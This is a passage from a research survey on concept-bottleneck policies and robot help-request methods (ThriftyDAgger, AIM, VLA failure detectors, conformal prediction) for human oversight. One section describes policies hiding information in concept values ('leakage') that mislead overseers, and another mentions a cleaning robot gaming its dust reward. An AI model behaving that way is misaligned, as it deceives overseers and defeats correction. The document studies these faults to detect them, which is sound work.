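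To train the concept layer, someone has to supply concept labels. Earlier methods assumed a label for every state the policy met in training, which can mean millions. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this to a few hundred or a few thousand by spreading a fixed query budget over several rounds:

1. Run the current policy and collect more states than the round's share of the budget can cover.
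2. Thin out near-duplicates by keeping each state only with a fixed probability, since consecutive frames are almost identical.
3. Train several concept models on the labels gathered so far, and ask about the states on which they disagree most.
4. Train the concept layer on all the labels, then freeze it.
5. Train the action layer by reinforcement learning, and go back to step 1 with the improved policy.

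For a feature with separate categories, disagreement is 1 minus the share of models that predict the most common value. If three of five models predict "open" and two predict "closed", the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For a numerical feature, disagreement is the variance of the models' predictions.

The rounds matter because a policy visits different states as it improves. In DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, a policy early in training rarely gets through the door. If the system collected all its labels at the start, few would cover states beyond the door.

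Ye and colleagues gave LICORICE 300 labelled states in each of two grid games, 500 in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, 3,000 in the Atari game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. An earlier method with no limit on labels used between 1 and 15 million labelled states. Both methods earned nearly the best possible reward in all five tasks, and the earlier method predicted the concepts clearly better only in Pong.

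The researchers also removed one part of LICORICE at a time. Each cell gives the share of the best possible reward, followed by the concept error (mean squared error for the cart and pole, share of wrong labels elsewhere).

| Task | Full LICORICE | One round only | No thinning | No choice by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.02 |
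| DoorKey | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.78 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.16 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.00 |
| Boxing | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.98 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.09 |

Each part mattered in at least one task, but the most important part varied by task. Asking for feedback in several rounds nearly doubled the reward in the cart-pole task but made almost no difference in the other three.

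In Dynamic Obstacles, where the agent must avoid moving balls, the reward fell from 0.99 to 0.58 without choice by disagreement, which is surprising because the concept error still rounded to zero. Perhaps the few remaining mistakes came just before collisions, when they would reduce the reward most, or perhaps one or two of the five runs failed for another reason. Either way, a low average concept error didn't guarantee good actions.

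In the main experiments, the labels came from the games' own code or memory rather than from people, so they were almost free of error. The budget also counts states, and each state needs a value for every concept. With seven concepts per state, Pong's 5,000 states require 35,000 values, and some of these are physical quantities that a person can't judge from a single frame. DoorKey requires 3,600 values, many of them simple facts such as whether the door is open, so asking a person to label them is much more realistic.

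Ye and colleagues also tested corrections while the policy was running. They corrupted the predicted concepts, which sharply reduced the reward. The reward rose as they restored the true values one concept at a time.

### Can another model supply the labels?

Ye and colleagues tried replacing the person with GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that accepts both images and text (a vision-language model).

| Task | GPT-4o's labelling error | Error of the trained concept layer | Share of best reward |
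|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.13 | 0.13 | 88% |
| DoorKey | 0.30 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Cart and pole (mean squared error) | 0.24 | 0.25 | under 25% |
| Boxing | 0.82 | 0.98 | under 25% |
| Pong | 0.87 | 0.73 | under 25% |

In the first three tasks, the concept layer's error rate was almost the same as the annotator's. In some tasks, collecting more labels made the results fluctuate instead of improving them. GPT-4o did best on simple categories in the grid games and worst where it had to give positions or speeds.

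Newer models can provide adequate labels for some real robot tasks. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to answer yes-or-no questions about camera images, such as whether the bread was inside the microwave. They trained a concept layer on the answers, and a decision tree used the concepts to choose the robot's next skill. With the previous step's concepts as additional input, the robot got through an average of 85% to 95% of each of three tasks before its first wrong choice, but only 37% of a coffee-making task. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly got through 5% to 68%, though ConceptTree had the advantage of training on expert demonstrations.

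These results don't show how much of the improvement since GPT-4o came from the model. Judging whether bread is inside a microwave is also easier than locating a boxer's glove to within five pixels. Wen and colleagues warn that machine labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations.

A person still seems better than a model at judging amounts and timing. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) studied short corrections to a robot policy whose parameters stayed fixed. A vision-language model given the same video as the person, and limited to the same form of correction, recovered none of the lost performance. Unlike the person, it hadn't judged how far the robot missed and when. The paper also cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. The model often seemed to interpret the task correctly but got the lift height, approach angle or timing wrong.

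An expert can also label fewer cases if a machine infers the labels of similar ones. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) encoded images with a pretrained vision model and collected expert labels for a small number of them. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, to infer the labels of images with similar encodings. The system requested labels for the concepts with the highest uncertainty.

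They measured concept accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. With 340 labelled images, their method scored 0.91 on pictures of simple shapes, while the best method that relied on machine labels scored 0.57. For skin lesions the scores were 0.67 and 0.42, and for birds 0.82 and 0.79. The machine annotators were CLIP and Grounding DINO, which are older than GPT-5.1, so the gap may be smaller with a current model. The tests also used image classifiers, which don't have to choose actions based on the concepts they learn.

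Another option is to limit the harm from wrong labels. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to reconstruct a vision-language model's concepts as a side task, without using them as input. The policy tolerated labelling errors in five simulated tasks and succeeded 80% of the time in one task on a real robot arm. But its actions don't have to depend on the concepts, so a person can't count on correcting an action by editing a concept.

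### Does a better representation give better behaviour?

The strongest reason for doubt comes from language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that scores answers and has itself learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model whose score passes through ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity:

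r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Each c is the answer's predicted score on one concept, and the weights w depend on the prompt. A query compares two answers on one concept, for example "Which of these two answers is more truthful?" The system picks the queries with the highest expected information gain, the measure from Houlsby and colleagues (the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions). Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in reverse order, presumably by mistake, since that would make the gain zero or negative.

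Choosing queries this way improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, but accuracy at predicting which answer was preferred was about the same with either method. The concept labels came from GPT-4o, and the researchers computed the preferences as a weighted sum of those labels. The preferences therefore depended only on the concepts, which should have made a link between the two kinds of accuracy more likely.

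A model can get a weighted sum right even when it gets the individual scores wrong. Suppose helpfulness and correctness each have a weight of 0.5, and the first answer is ahead by 0.8 on helpfulness but behind by 0.2 on correctness. Its reward is then higher by 0.3. A model that puts the first answer ahead by 0.3 on both also gets 0.3, so it predicts the right preference but is wrong about which answer is more correct. Since the model was also trained on preference labels, it could learn such combinations directly. Laguna and colleagues suggest instead that noisy or biased feedback made preference accuracy unstable.

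Research on other systems also shows no steady link between how well a model performs and how similar it is to humans. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that image models with better object recognition often match human similarity judgements less well. It also describes a U-shaped result, in which models very similar or very dissimilar to humans learned new tasks from a few examples better than models in between.

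A better representation therefore seems to improve behaviour only in some cases. On cases like those in training, a system can often do well with a faulty representation, because the errors cancel out or don't affect its choice. A better representation is more likely to help when the system has to learn something new from little data, as in SIRL's tests with new preferences, or when a person needs to find and correct a mistake. In the example above, the faulty reward model would fail once a prompt required correctness alone, but a test on familiar cases would not reveal the fault or the benefit of fixing it.

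### When the list of features is wrong

Concept labels can only correct features that someone has listed. The survey by Bobu and colleagues repeats a standard example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dust it collects and learns to tip the dust out and sweep it up again. The robot's representation includes the amount collected but not the dust it adds to the floor, so more labels for the amount collected wouldn't help.

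A person can change the list by describing what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method in which a language model edits a robot's features in response to a complaint. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX works in three steps:

1. **Add** a missing feature, here the distance to the laptop. The language model also writes the code that computes it.
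2. **Generalise** features that are too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. **Mask** features that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then uses demonstrations to learn how much weight to give each remaining feature. In seven grid tasks with different faults in the feature list, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is the worst reward and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in a single step gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99.

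Twelve people then corrected simulated robot arms in a series of five changing scenes. They rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than both alternatives. The researchers had told them which preference to teach, and it was always a common-sense one, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense and fails when a person wants something unusual. It also doesn't account for how much a feature should matter, so it misses the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

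With FLEX, the person has to notice the bad movement first. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let the robot start the exchange. Their method, ASQ, looks for features on the list that the person's demonstrations may not have taught. If someone keeps the cup 29, 30 and 31 cm from the laptop in three demonstrations, the variance is 1, and the person was probably controlling that distance. If the distances are 10, 25 and 40 cm, the variance is 225, and the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright.

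ASQ compares each feature's variance with the variances produced by simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature and by those who ignore it. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the data and names them in a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person responds with new demonstrations. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant, so the robot doesn't ask about every fork on the table.

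Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations raised the reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature. The demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more of them, and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned before asking.

Naming the feature helped mainly because the researchers then knew what each demonstration was about. They gave the named feature more weight when learning from the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce participants' workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's movement, and two preferred the plain request. The robot always named the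 right feature in this study, so the researchers tested ASQ's detection of neglected features only in simulation.

### When a concept carries hidden information

Even a complete list of concepts can mislead an overseer if the concepts don't mean what their names suggest. A concept layer usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the policy may learn to encode extra information in small differences between these numbers. For example, a robot could give "cup upright" a value of 0.91 for plastic cups and 0.97 for glasses, and its action layer could use the difference to choose a grip. An overseer would read both values as "yes". Researchers call this leakage. In a related fault, entanglement, one concept's value partly depends on another concept.

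Debole and colleagues report an example from a dataset of celebrity portraits, where the task was to predict gender from concepts such as hair colour and make-up. A model trained on machine labels scored 0.99 on the task but only 0.58 on the concepts. A model trained on a full set of human labels scored 0.77 on the concepts but slightly less on the task, at 0.96. The first model's high task score despite its low concept score suggests that its concept values contained other information about the portraits.

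LICORICE has some protection against leakage because it freezes the concept layer before it trains the action layer, so training for reward can't directly change what a concept encodes. ConceptTree has less protection because its concept layer also learns to predict the right skill. A person can check any such policy for leakage by replacing the predicted concepts with their true values. If this makes the actions worse, the action layer was probably relying on something other than the concepts' stated meaning.

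A correction by Wen and colleagues shows why an overseer should also check how the policy uses a concept. A robot had already put bread in a microwave, but its policy chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, which most people would read as a weak yes, but the decision tree's threshold was 0.578, so the policy followed the "no" branch. Setting the value to 1 produced the right action but left the threshold unchanged, so the next value of 0.555 would lead to the same mistake.

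## How does a policy recognise an action it should ask about?

In the microwave example, a person had to notice that the robot was about to open a door it should have closed. A policy that asks before it acts needs a warning sign it can compute by itself, without access to the right answer. ProtoHAIL's risk test can't provide this, because it takes the right answer from a log. Robotics researchers have developed several signals that don't need it, and one of the earliest is a prediction of whether the expert would act differently from the policy.

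### Predicting disagreement with the expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict when a driving policy is unsafe. The method starts with camera frames labelled with the expert's steering angle. A frame counts as unsafe if the policy's angle differs from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference of 0.0025). About 22% of the first training frames were unsafe by this standard. The second network learns to predict the label from the policy's own encoding of the image, so it doesn't need the expert's answer while the car is moving. When it predicts "unsafe", the expert takes over, and SafeDAgger adds only these frames to the training data.

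Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. A cloned policy drove badly by itself but completed all its laps when the second network could hand control to the expert. The expert then drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of retraining, the policy needed no help, and it improved faster than a policy trained with DAgger on the same number of frames.

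SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to take control from the policy and to give it back. If the predicted difference hovers around that threshold, control can keep switching, and each switch interrupts whatever else the overseer was doing. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) cut the number of switches by an average of 60% in three simulated tasks. On a real robot that handled fabric, it reports 60% fewer switches and a 60% higher success rate than SafeDAgger. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same laboratory, explains that in LazyDAgger the overseer keeps control until the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. At that stage the system can compare the overseer's action with the policy's proposal directly, so it doesn't have to predict the difference.

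However, disagreement is a poor measure of danger. A gripper moving through empty space can be five centimetres off the expert's path without consequence, while the same error next to a glass breaks it. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that any single threshold will be too strict far from danger or too loose close to it. They tested the threshold rule with the expert's real action instead of a prediction, so a better predictor wouldn't solve the problem. In their simulation of a pendulum that the policy had to stabilise, the policy and the expert sometimes agreed by chance in states the policy had never learned to handle. The rule let the policy act in those states, many of which were dangerous.

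### Measuring the policy's doubt

Menda and colleagues proposed measuring doubt as well, using the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of networks. High variance can indicate danger if experts keep a safe distance from trouble, because dangerous states are then rare in the recordings, and the networks tend to propose different actions where they have little training data.

In the pendulum task, a limit on variance kept the policy close to states that the expert had labelled. In a simulated running task, it trained a better policy than a limit on disagreement did, for the same loss of performance during training. The full EnsembleDAgger rule combines the two and lets the policy act only if

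‖ā − a_E‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where ā is the networks' average action, a_E is the expert's action, σ² is the variance, and τ and χ are the two thresholds. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which still uses this rule as its baseline, notes that the expert has to provide an action at every step. The combined rule therefore makes training safer without freeing the expert to do anything else. Only the variance test can tell a system when to call someone who isn't already there.

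Menda and colleagues had no method for choosing the thresholds. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues learned one from the moments when a human driver took control. They recorded the networks' uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values, because the policies at the later takeovers were closest to the finished one. They then tested the finished policy in simulation, starting it in states above and below the threshold. When it started below, it had 12 times fewer collisions per metre and left the road 20 times less often than when it started above. With a threshold three times as high, the system classed dangerous parts of the road as safe, and with one a third as high, it classed safe parts as dangerous.

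This is good evidence that doubt is related to danger, at least in driving. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the policy and left automatic requests for help to future work. The threshold is an average, so some takeovers must have happened below it, unless they all happened at the same level of doubt. A system that used the threshold to request help would miss those takeovers.

### Adding the chance of failure

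In some tasks the expert has to pass close to danger every time. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a fork towards someone's mouth. The recordings contain many examples of such a state, often called a bottleneck, so the variance between the networks' outputs is low. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in these states. ThriftyDAgger therefore calculates both the novelty of a state and the risk of the proposed action.

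The system measures novelty as the variance among the actions that five networks predict, each trained on a different random sample of the expert's data. An action has several components, such as movement in each direction and rotation of the gripper, so the system averages the variance across components.

For risk, a further network estimates Q(s, a), the chance that the policy will complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then continues without help. The risk is

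Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The network learns from recorded steps. If s is a goal state, training moves Q(s, a) towards 1. Otherwise, it moves Q(s, a) towards γ·Q(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. Each estimate is based on the next one, so information about success spreads backwards through a run. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999 and limited runs to 175 steps in their main experiment. Certain success 175 steps away still counts as 0.98, so Q is close to the undiscounted probability of success.

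The estimate has to reflect what the current policy can do, so in that experiment the system also collected 10 test runs from the policy every 2,000 steps. Failures in a simulator do little harm, but a robot that handles glass would break some of it while learning to estimate its risk.

The overseer specifies the share of steps on which the system should request help, and the system sets its thresholds from that share. If the share is 1%, the system sets the novelty threshold at the 99th percentile of novelty among the states the policy has visited, and does the same for risk. It requests help when either number is above its threshold. Because the 1% applies to each signal separately, the two together can trigger requests on almost twice the specified share of steps. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. A percentile only ranks states against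 one another, so a state below the threshold is not guaranteed to be safe.

The rule for handing control back is stricter. The policy's proposal must differ from the overseer's action by less than the average difference across the states the overseer has visited, and the risk must be below the median. So a policy that loses control in the riskiest 1% of states regains it only in the safer half. This leads to fewer but longer interventions.

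Suppose the novelty threshold is 0.05 and the risk threshold is 0.6, and consider two states in a task where a robot threads a ring over a peg:

- **Familiar but dangerous.** The ring is touching the edge of the peg. Every demonstration passed through this position, so the networks agree and novelty is 0.01. But the policy gets the ring stuck here seven times out of ten, so Q is 0.3 and risk is 0.7. A system that used variance alone would carry on. ThriftyDAgger requests help.
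- **Novel but harmless.** The empty gripper is off to one side, where no demonstration went. The networks propose different directions, and novelty is 0.09. There is nothing to hit, and the policy would succeed 95% of the time. ThriftyDAgger requests help anyway.

Hoque and colleagues rely on the risk estimate only in familiar states. The risk network has never trained on states similar to an unfamiliar one, so it might estimate low risk there even when the gripper is about to hit something. Letting low risk override high novelty would avoid the seemingly unnecessary request in the harmless state, but the system might then also fail to ask before a collision.

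### Did the two signals improve learning?

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on this ring-and-peg task in simulation. Each interactive method began with 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps, while a person helped through a keyboard. ThriftyDAgger's requested rate was 1%. Afterwards, each policy made 100 attempts without help. In the table, the per-episode figures cover only successful training episodes, and the last column counts all human actions after the 30 demonstrations.

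| Method | Unaided successes out of 100 | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Added human actions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, with 15 extra demonstrations | 24 | – | – | 1,317 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 0.79 | 35.1 | 2,555 |
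| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 0.99 | 7.8 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 | 4,153 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the most successful policy, ahead even of HG-DAgger, in which the person chose when to step in. Removing either signal cut ThriftyDAgger's successes from 73 to 49.

But ThriftyDAgger also used far more human help. The person controlled the robot for 42% of the training steps, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger. Removing the risk signal reduced the added human actions by more than three quarters, so the version without it had much less data to learn from. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of asking at better moments from the benefit of more data. Something besides the amount of data clearly matters too, since LazyDAgger got twice as many successes as behaviour cloning from fewer added actions. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge the extra actions, but argue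 that the burden on the person is similar to that of SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger when interruptions are more burdensome than the time spent helping.

In a cable-routing task on a real surgical robot, ThriftyDAgger used 15.2 human actions per successful episode and HG-DAgger used a similar number, 13.9. ThriftyDAgger's policy then succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts, and HG-DAgger's in 10 of 15. This difference is too small to show that either method was better.

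The two signals can also guide requests after training. When the ring-and-peg policies each made 20 more attempts and could ask for help, the full method succeeded every time, the version without risk 18 times, and the version without novelty 12 times. Novelty may therefore have been the more important signal at this stage, although the versions had also trained different policies.

### When the goal itself is uncertain

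ThriftyDAgger relies on a program that can tell whether the robot has reached its goal. In other tasks, the demonstrations leave the goal unclear. If someone places a vase in the centre of a table, they may want it in the centre, or above a cup, or anywhere on the table. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to choose questions in this situation. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from demonstrations to the reward function that the demonstrator seems to be following. Many reward functions usually fit, so their method measures how badly the policy would do if a different one were correct:

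1. Draw a sample of reward functions, favouring those that best explain the demonstrations.
2. Take the most probable reward function and compute the best policy for it, π.
3. For each state s and each sampled reward function R, compute the policy's loss, V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s). Here V^π_R(s) is the total reward that π can expect from s onwards under R, and V*_R(s) is the total for the best possible policy.
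4. For each state, find the 0.95 value-at-risk, the level that the loss stays at or below in 95% of the samples. (Brown and colleagues use an upper confidence bound on this number, since a finite sample only approximates it.)
5. Ask the expert what to do in the state where this value is largest, add the answer to the demonstrations, and repeat until the largest value falls below a chosen limit.

Brown and colleagues' method can select different questions from one that asks where uncertainty is greatest. Suppose in one state going left is better under half the samples and going right is better under the other half, but a wrong turn loses only 0.1. The entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and the value-at-risk is 0.1. In a second state, the policy's action is best under 90% of the samples but loses 5 under the other 10%. The entropy is only 0.47 bits, but the value-at-risk is 5. A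 method based on entropy would ask about the first state, while Brown and colleagues' method would ask about the second.

The measure does not capture rare disasters. If only 2% of the samples implied the loss of 5 and the rest implied no loss, the 0.95 value-at-risk would be zero.

Brown and colleagues also show how their method avoids questions that can't improve the policy. They compared it with an earlier uncertainty-based method in a small grid with coloured squares of unknown value. The first question from both methods was about the same square in the bottom right corner. The earlier method's next question was about another square next to a blue one, while theirs was about a square next to a yellow one. Every route from the right-hand side crosses blue, so learning how bad blue is couldn't change which route is best.

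The calculation depends on both the representation and a model of how actions change the state. If the encoding doesn't separate glass from plastic, no sampled reward function can either, so the calculation shows no risk in confusing them.

### Learning where an expert would step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) returns to predicting disagreement, but with a signal that can rise before the mistake happens. Its method, AIM, trains a network to score actions by how likely an expert would be to intervene. The expert's own actions get a target of −1, and the policy's proposals get +1 if they differ from the expert's action by more than a set amount. A further training rule passes high scores back to earlier steps, much as ThriftyDAgger passes back its estimate of success.

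The expert supervises the first two runs and intervenes at will. After that, the system requests help when an action's score is above the 95th percentile of scores for states the policy has visited. It takes control back once its proposals are close enough to the expert's actions.

Cai and colleagues compared the methods in a driving simulator with a budget of 2,000 steps of expert involvement. For HG-DAgger, the budget includes the time the expert spent watching. Each figure is the share of test drives in which the policy reached its destination.

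| Method | Success rate | Expert actions used in training |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 84% | – |
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 900 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 |
| AIM without passing scores back | 57% | – |

AIM lost its advantage without the rule that passes scores back, so looking ahead seems to have been essential. In a grid game with four rooms, AIM succeeded 63% of the time after about 400 expert actions, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 38% for EnsembleDAgger after 2,000.

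ThriftyDAgger did no better than HG-DAgger in the driving task, even with more than twice as many expert actions. This adds to the doubt about whether its lead in the ring-and-peg task came from well-timed questions. But Cai and colleagues' description of ThriftyDAgger's test for requesting help includes its variance but not its estimate of success. If their version left that estimate out, the comparison is unfair to ThriftyDAgger.

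A larger limitation of AIM's results is that the experts were trained networks. In the supervised runs, these networks intervened whenever their action differed from the policy's by more than the set amount, and AIM learned to predict the outcome of that test. A human driver might ignore a harmless difference and react strongly to a small one near a cyclist, so it isn't clear that AIM would predict a person's interventions as well. Menda and colleagues' objection to SafeDAgger also applies to AIM, since it treats every difference above the set amount alike.

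Cai and colleagues also say that requests become rarer as the policy improves because its scores fall. But the threshold is a percentile that the system keeps recalculating, so it falls too, and about 5% of the visited states will be above it however good the policy becomes. Shorter interventions could explain part of the decline they observed.

### Failure detectors for large robot models

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training several copies to measure their disagreement is expensive, and many of these models don't give probabilities for the movements they generate. Researchers have therefore built detectors that run alongside a trained model and raise an alarm, which an engineer can use to trigger a request for help.

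A common measure of such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Even when a model provides probabilities, they can be a poor guide to failure. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts may open and close an empty gripper at random while moving the arm. A policy that imitates them will be uncertain about the gripper when its position doesn't matter. For OpenVLA, one of these models, the average probability of its actions predicted failure on simulated household tasks with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.48, no better than guessing.

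Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small network to predict success from the sequence of probabilities. Training moves each prediction towards the next one and the last towards the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. This is close to how ThriftyDAgger learns Q. The AUROC rose to 0.74 on tasks from the detector's training data and 0.73 on new ones, so the probabilities did contain information that a trained detector could use.

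A detector can also use the model's internal state. With another model, π₀, one such detector had an AUROC of 0.89 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new ones. SAFE, an earlier detector with a similar network and the same inputs, scored 0.80 and 0.65. On a real robot arm, the new detector's AUROC fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.68 on new ones. The detector also needs examples of failure, and the real-arm dataset had 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. Collecting that many would be expensive if failures caused damage.

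In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) present a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute. They make four copies of the model and add small random changes to some of each copy's weights. The original controls the robot, and the alarm score is the variance between its proposed movements and those of the copies. They set the alarm threshold using successful runs under familiar conditions.

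The detector was tested in 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, changed surroundings or objects that looked different. Its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a detector that generated several movements from one unaltered model and measured how much they varied. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.76. In failed runs, the alarm came a little over halfway through on average, which may be too late to prevent some kinds of harm.

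The best signal varied with the setting. Lee and Har trained a real robot to pick up a green cup and tested it with a black one. A detector that measured the novelty of the model's internal encoding had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for their own detector. They also had to adjust the size of their detector's random changes for the real robot. At three times the chosen size, its AUROC dropped to 0.40, worse than guessing. They used ten failed runs to help choose the size, so their method still partly depends on having examples of failure.

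*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses separate scores for the situation and the action, as ThriftyDAgger does. The situation score measures how far the model's internal state is from those in successful runs, and the system can pause the robot if the distance is too large. Otherwise the model proposes several movements, and the robot carries out the one the system predicts will deviate least from an expert's. The action score only ranks the proposals, so if they are all dangerous but the internal state looks normal, the robot carries out the top-ranked one without asking.

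### When a policy is confidently wrong

All these signals can fail when a policy is confidently wrong, because it then does not ask for help. Cai and colleagues recorded an example in their driving simulator, where the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert would have intervened, but the variance between the networks stayed below the threshold for requesting help.

Networks trained on the same data can all learn the same mistake. Lee and Har cite evidence that vision-language-action models sometimes ignore an instruction and repeat a memorised movement. In one of their tests, the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. Their detector predicted that failure. But in one group of tests with moved objects, where the robot failed 79% of the time, the detector's balanced accuracy was only 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

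Estimates of success measure the chance of completing the task, which isn't the same as the chance of avoiding harm. If a robot knocks over a glass on its way to the goal and the goal test checks only the final position of the ring, the run counts as a success, and the risk network is trained to rate the movement as safe. SafeDAgger's second network uses the policy's own encoding, so it can't detect a danger that the encoding leaves out.

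A policy may fail to ask when it should because its uncertainty and estimated risk are both low. Finding these cases takes information from outside the policy, such as from an overseer who checks its representation or takes over without being asked. Takeovers in these cases may be the most useful to record, because they show where the policy should have asked.

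## How is the threshold for asking set, and what can it guarantee?

For any warning signal, someone has to choose the level at which the system stops acting and asks an expert. ThriftyDAgger sets this threshold at a percentile of the signal's values in the states the robot has visited, which controls how often the robot asks but not how often it fails. An operator would usually rather specify a failure rate, such as 15% of tasks, and have the system find the threshold that achieves it.

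### Why a confidence score isn't enough

The simplest rule is to ask whenever the policy's confidence in its best option is below a fixed number, such as 0.85. This would work if options with a confidence of 0.85 were right 85% of the time. But *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), a study of robots that follow written directions through buildings, points out that neural networks are often overconfident. Uncertainty estimates also tend to get worse in places unlike those in the training data. A threshold of 0.85 can therefore give different error rates for different models, or for one model in different buildings.

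A raw score can also make a robot too cautious. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried a rule that lists a language model's options from most to least likely until their total confidence exceeds the target success rate, and asks for help when the list has more than one option. With a target of 75%, a robot sorting food would have asked at 87% of its steps. The researchers had to lower the nominal target to 58% to get the planning success they wanted. Another model, GPT-3.5, favoured options labelled D or E over those labelled A or B, so its confidence partly depended on the order of the list.

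### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the fixed number with one measured on held-out cases. Suppose a model gives a confidence to each of several options. The method has four steps:

1. Collect N cases like those the robot will meet, and label the right option in each.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Here ε is the error rate the operator will tolerate, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this score q.
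4. In each new case, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. It can act when the confidences are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, because only one option remains, but it should ask when they are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, because two remain.

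The method works because the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of 20 positions among them. The chance that it takes one of the lowest 18 is 90%, and in those cases the right option is on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces a high q, which makes the lists longer and the questions more frequent. With 19 cases the method can support an error rate of 5%, but an error rate of 1% would require a 20th score, so the robot would have to keep every option.

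Ren and colleagues applied this in 2023 to KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability to each letter rather than to each full sentence, since longer sentences tend to be less probable. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the options for both may pass the threshold. The robot then asks which bowl the person means.

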